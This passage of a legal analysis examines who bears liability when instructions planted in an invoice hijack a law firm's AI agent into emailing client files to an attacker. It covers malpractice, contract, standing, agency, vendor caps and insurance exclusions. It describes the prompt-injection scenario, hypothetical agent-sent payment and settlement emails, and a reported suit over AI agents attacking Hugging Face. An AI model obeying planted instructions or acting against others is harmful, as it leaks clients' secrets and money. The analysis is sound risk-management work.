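B's problem is different because she may have lost no money. Boasberg contrasted Guo's case with *Randolph v. ING* (2009), in which a burglar stole an insurance company employee's laptop containing customers' Social Security numbers. Nobody could show that the burglar wanted the data or had looked at it, and the District's highest court held that a greater risk of future identity theft was not an injury. Guo had an injury because the hacker published his papers as part of a campaign against him. B's case falls between the two. The attacker deliberately made the agent send documents out but, as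 far as anyone knows, has not yet used hers.

### Breach of fiduciary duty and breach of contract

Lawyers are fiduciaries, so they owe clients loyalty and candour as well as care. A client who sues on this basis must prove that the lawyer breached a fiduciary duty and that the breach caused an injury. The hard part is showing more than the carelessness that already supports the malpractice claim. In the District of Columbia, a court should dismiss one of the two claims if both rest on the same facts and seek the same relief. Boasberg thought it was too early to do that, partly because Guo had accused Clark Hill of misleading him.

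A could bring a separate fiduciary claim if the firm had told it something untrue, for example that no AI system could open its files, or had hidden the theft to avoid embarrassment. On the present facts, such a claim adds little to A's case.

To claim breach of contract, the client must show a valid contract, a duty under it, a breach and damage. The duty is the hard part to establish, because engagement letters seldom mention computer security. Guo's claim survived, "if just barely". His letter promised competent representation and regular information, and he alleged that the firm broke both promises by misleading him about where it kept his papers. Boasberg warned that Guo would later have to choose among several theories and support his choice much better.

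A contract claim is strongest for a client that set its own terms. If A's guidelines for outside lawyers had forbidden the use of AI on its matters without permission, the firm would have broken its promise by connecting the agent to A's file, and A would not need experts on reasonable care. A could win at least a token sum without proving any loss, but to recover the $2 million it would have to prove what the negotiation would have produced.

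### Class actions and the problem of standing

Law firms also hold personal information about people who were never their clients, such as employees, patients and customers of the companies they represent. After a large theft, the people whose information was taken, clients included, often sue as a group, as they did repeatedly in 2026. Law360's *Fox Rothschild Sued Over Data Breach Tied To Ransom Group* and *Seyfarth Failed To Guard Client Data From Hack, Suit Alleges* describe two proposed class actions. Law360's *Squire Patton, Baker McKenzie Hit With Data Breach Suits* describes two more, in which the plaintiffs also complain that the firms took about two months to notify them. The breach at Blank Rome may be the closest parallel to a deceived AI agent, since LawFuel's *Simple Human Error Leads to Major Blank Rome Data Breach* (2026) attributes it to a person's mistake. These are allegations,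 and no court has yet found any of these firms liable.

Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe shows what such a case can cost. Hackers breached the firm in 2023 and exposed names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Orrick first reported about 153,000 victims, but more than 638,000 people eventually received notices. ABA Journal's *Judge gives final OK to $8M settlement in Orrick data breach* sets out the terms that a federal judge in California approved in November 2024:

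- $75 for anyone in the class, without documents
- up to $2,500 for documented expenses and up to $7,500 for extraordinary losses
- up to $125 for time spent, at $25 an hour
- another $150 for Californians with a claim under the state's privacy law

Orrick denied liability. Swift (2024) reported in *Orrick will get final approval for $8 million data breach settlement* that the firm also had to improve its data security. Gunster, a Florida firm, agreed to pay $8.5 million over a 2022 breach.

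The $8 million settlement comes to about $12.50 for each class member. The victims' lawyers asked for $2 million of it, which would leave enough to pay 80,000 people $75 each, or one in eight members of the class. Payments of that size are possible because most people never claim. By the hearing, the lawyers had received tens of thousands of claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Orrick Gains Approval for $8 Million Settlement in Breach Suit*.

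Class members suing in federal court must first show standing, which requires each of them to have suffered a concrete injury. The U.S. Supreme Court tightened this requirement in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people sue for damages over the false label. The other 6,332 could not, because neither a false label that stays in the bureau's own files nor the risk that somebody might see it later is a concrete injury.

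Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how much misuse of stolen data a victim has to show. A theft through an agent may give victims better evidence than an ordinary hack, which often leaves a firm unsure which files the hackers read. In the invoice example, the agent's log shows that it sent B's records to a particular address at a particular minute, so B can prove that a stranger received them. B could also sue in a state court, where the federal standing rule does not apply. She might still lose there, because *Randolph* was a decision about what counts as an injury under local law, and a state court could apply the same reasoning.

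A has standing, since losing $2 million is plainly an injury. The invoice example doesn't involve a class action because only two clients were affected. If B were a hospital and the agent had sent out its patient list, a class action could easily follow.

### Is the agent's act the firm's act?

A's malpractice claim is based on the permissions that people at the firm carelessly chose, so it doesn't depend on treating the agent's email as the firm's own act. Whether the email counts as the firm's act matters if the firm was careful, or if somebody relied on what the agent wrote.

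The firm can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that under a new California statute, a defendant who developed or used an AI system may not argue that the technology itself was to blame, but may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

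ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* goes further, saying that firms are as responsible for what these systems produce as they are for a person's mistakes. That is right about professional responsibility in general, but liability in tort depends on whether courts treat the software as an employee or a tool. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness on the job even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts treated software like an employee, a firm with a tightly restricted agent would be liable whenever an attacker fooled the agent. If they treat it as a tool, the firm is liable only for carelessness in choosing, configuring or supervising it. Treating software as a tool fits existing law better, and under that approach a careful firm should not be liable.

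Apparent authority becomes an issue when someone relies on the agent's messages. Under this doctrine, a business is bound by what someone does in its name if the business's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the person had authority. Suppose the hijacked agent emails a third client from the firm's real billing address, asking it to pay a $90,000 retainer into a new bank account, and the client pays the thief. The client has a good argument that it has paid its bill, because the firm set up the email account and let a program write to clients from it. If the thief had used a lookalike address, the firm could deny any connection to the message.

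The client's argument weakens if the engagement letter said the firm never changes bank details by email. Stolen wire transfers are already a major source of claims against law firms, and the insurers that the broker EPIC surveyed in 2026 called them common and largely preventable.

Suppose instead that the agent emails A's opponent and accepts $400,000 on A's behalf. The opponent would find it harder to hold A to this settlement, because in many states a lawyer can't settle a case without the client's actual permission. An opponent who had planted the invoice couldn't claim to have been misled. Lockton's *Why Agentic AI Is a Core Enterprise and Governance Risk*, an insurance broker's guide for law firms, recommends that no agent bind the firm, transfer money or write to outsiders without a person's authorisation, a rule that would prevent both disputes.

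### What the firm can recover from the AI vendor

The firm will want the vendor to share the cost, but the first obstacle is their contract. Standard software terms commonly disclaim any promise that the product is secure against every attack, exclude indirect losses, and cap the vendor's total liability, often at a year's fees. If the firm pays $5,000 a month, that cap would be $60,000. The firm could recover even less, because the vendor would argue that A's worse settlement is an indirect loss.

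secureagentics, in *Who is actually accountable*, a security newsletter, complains that AI companies admit that attackers can hijack their products and then disclaim liability, so that the customer inherits the problem. This is too sweeping for large law firms, which can negotiate. It is probably a fair description of a ten-lawyer firm that clicked "accept".

Many contracts raise or remove the cap if the vendor breaches its duty of confidentiality. The firm should argue that the vendor did so, but the vendor can reasonably reply that its own servers kept the memo secret and that the agent sent it out through the firm's email account, using access the firm had granted. A clause would help the firm more if it expressly covered disclosures caused by instructions in material the product processes.

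The firm may also have an indemnity, a promise to pay claims that other people bring. Software vendors often give one for copyright claims, but that wouldn't help with stolen client files. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) advises businesses to check their contracts with customers and AI vendors for gaps. A law firm, for example, might have promised a corporate client unlimited compensation for a leak while the vendor has promised the firm $60,000.

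The cap binds the firm but not A, who never signed the vendor's contract. A could therefore sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product. According to PYMNTS, plaintiffs would likely allege that the agent had a defective design or inadequate safeguards, or that its developer failed to warn users about its limits. Florida's attorney general has used this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

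A would face two difficulties. First, courts have not settled whether software like this counts as a product, and Mondaq's *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks on AI* says it is unclear whether failing to test for prompt injection would be negligence, a product defect or something else. Second, and probably worse, many states bar people from recovering purely financial losses under product liability law, and often under negligence law too. A's loss is purely financial, since nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

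PYMNTS also cites the case against Workday, a maker of HR software. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That case probably won't help A much, because it relied on employment statutes that cover an employer's agents, and malpractice law has no equivalent.

A vendor that has published warnings about prompt injection has a defence to the claim that it failed to warn customers, and can argue that the firm knowingly took the risk. But the warnings also prove that the vendor knew of the danger. If the vendor could easily have shipped the agent with access to one matter at a time, a warning in the documentation may not excuse a default setting that gave it access to all of them. The firm can use the warnings against the vendor only if they were vague or the sales pitch contradicted them. A can use a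 clear warning as some of the best evidence that the firm should have foreseen the theft.

A lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit sued the company in California over its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. No outsider had hijacked those agents, so a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't necessarily help a law firm whose agent was hijacked. An American Bar Association task force expects courts to decide who is at fault case by case, without a broad federal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026).

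### The attacker

The attacker is the person most clearly at fault and the least likely to pay. Bush and Gray list trade secret, unfair competition, fraud and computer access laws as possible grounds for suing someone who plants instructions outside court. Federal trade secret law covers theft, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but it would fit a stolen takeover plan better than A's memo, because a trade secret must have economic value that comes from being secret. The federal computer crime statute requires intent, which a person who writes a malicious invoice clearly has, though the attacker might argue that only the firm's own agent entered its systems. These claims matter mainly if A can connect the theft to its opponent, a defendant A could locate and who would have money to pay.

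### Malpractice insurance and cyber insurance

A malpractice policy covers claims that clients bring over a lawyer's professional work. A cyber policy covers the consequences of an attack on the firm's computers, including costs the firm incurs before anybody sues.

Firms that have only malpractice insurance can face large uninsured costs after a cyberattack. USI Affinity's *Cyber Coverage Misconceptions Putting Law Firms at Risk* says that a malpractice policy generally pays only after somebody demands money or services, and that about 70% of the financial damage from a cyberattack is the firm's own expense, such as investigators and data recovery. It also says that only 40% of law firms report having cyber insurance. USI Affinity sells that insurance, so its figures deserve some caution, but malpractice policies do normally require a demand before they pay.

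| Cost of the invoice theft | Malpractice policy | Cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim for a worse settlement | Probably covered, unless the policy excludes AI | Depends heavily on the wording |
| Investigators, notices and data recovery | Usually not covered | Usually covered, up to a limit |
| Lost billable hours | Not covered | Covered under some policies |

Each insurer has a reason to send the firm to the other. The malpractice insurer can say that paying an expert's bill is office administration, not legal work. Sean Burke, a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, expects insurers to argue similarly that filing invented citations without checking them falls outside legal services. The malpractice insurer's argument seems weak against A's complaint that its lawyers failed to keep its secrets, because keeping them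 is part of what a client hires a lawyer to do.

The cyber insurer can argue that nobody gained unauthorised access, because the agent had permission to open both files and send email. The firm would answer that the person directing the agent had no permission. The firm can take some encouragement from Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, which describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI risks because many insurers still treat AI incidents like other data breaches or deceptions. But Snape's *AI sharpens attacks on law firms* (2026) reports that specialist underwriters see uncertain coverage and low sublimits, which are smaller caps on particular kinds of loss. A policy with an overall limit of $1 million might pay only $100,000 for a deception.

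### The new AI exclusions

Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered losses involving it by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares this with the early years of hacking, when insurers ended up covering data breaches they had not priced into their premiums. They responded by excluding those breaches and then selling separate cyber policies.

In 2025 Sensei Enterprises' *AI Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* warned law firms that their policies might already exclude AI without their noticing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard insurance forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation, and which often exclude cyber losses anyway. A law firm whose client files were stolen would therefore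 probably lose little coverage because of these exclusions.

Exclusions in professional policies matter far more. Crawford describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced for several kinds of policy, including the errors and omissions cover that professionals buy. It excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI, and its definition of AI is so broad that an email program with suggested replies could count as AI. Haynes Boone quotes another exclusion, from an actual policy, that applies to claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. Either exclusion would very likely bar A's claim.

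The firm could still contest the exclusion, because courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that a court may refuse to enforce an exclusion that would remove all the cover the customer paid for, especially if AI had only a remote connection with the loss. The argument about lost cover gets stronger as lawyers use AI for more of their work, but the point about remote connection doesn't help here, because the agent opened the files and sent them.

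It is uncertain how many law firms have such an exclusion. Burke said in 2026 that the vast majority of law firms' malpractice policies have no express AI exclusion. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that law firms could be the first to get tighter wording, and ACEDS says some malpractice insurers are already limiting cover for more autonomous systems. Seven of the 13 malpractice insurers in EPIC's survey had seen more AI-related claims over the past year. Together, the 13 cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American firms.

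A firm that uses an agent should therefore ask its broker, in writing and before renewal, whether each policy would cover a theft caused by planted instructions. It should also take care when answering the insurer's questions, which Bush and Gray note have begun to cover AI controls. A firm that wrongly says a person approves every outgoing message gives the insurer a reason to refuse a claim.

Lawyers may also face professional discipline, which insurance covers poorly. Some malpractice policies pay part of a lawyer's legal fees in a disciplinary case, but no policy can protect the lawyer from suspension. The partners who approved the agent's permissions would be more exposed to discipline than A's own lawyer. For a first violation without dishonesty, a reprimand seems likelier than suspension, though a lawyer who hid the theft from clients could face a harsher penalty. A small firm can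 still lose clients over a public reprimand, and A might use the disciplinary findings to support a claim against the firm.

### Dividing the loss in the invoice example

Suppose A's settlement is $2 million worse and the firm spends $150,000 on investigators, notices and repairs, for a total loss of $2.15 million. Suppose also that the vendor pays its full cap of $60,000. The table excludes deductibles and legal fees. It is based on the assumptions that the cyber policy covers only the response costs and that the vendor's money goes towards those costs first.

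| What happens | Client A | Firm | Malpractice insurer | Cyber insurer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proves its loss and both policies pay | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| A proves its loss, but the malpractice policy excludes AI | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, and the firm has no cyber policy | $0 | $2,090,000 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| A can't prove that it would have got more | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 | $60,000 |

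The vendor never pays more than 3% of the total. Doubling its cap would take a lot of negotiating and save the firm or its insurers only another $60,000, while removing an AI exclusion from the malpractice policy could save the firm $2 million.

The first row also assumes a high enough policy limit. Many small firms carry a malpractice limit of $1 million, and under many policies defence costs count against it. Eleven of the 13 insurers in EPIC's survey said that these costs had risen materially. If the defence costs $300,000, only $700,000 is left for A, and the firm owes the other $1.3 million. A ten-lawyer firm may not have that much, so A could win its claim and still bear part of the loss.

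B isn't in the table because she can't prove that she lost any money. The cyber insurer may pay for the letter telling her about the theft and perhaps for credit monitoring, but credit monitoring doesn't keep a medical history private. Unless the thief uses or publishes her records, she may get no compensation.
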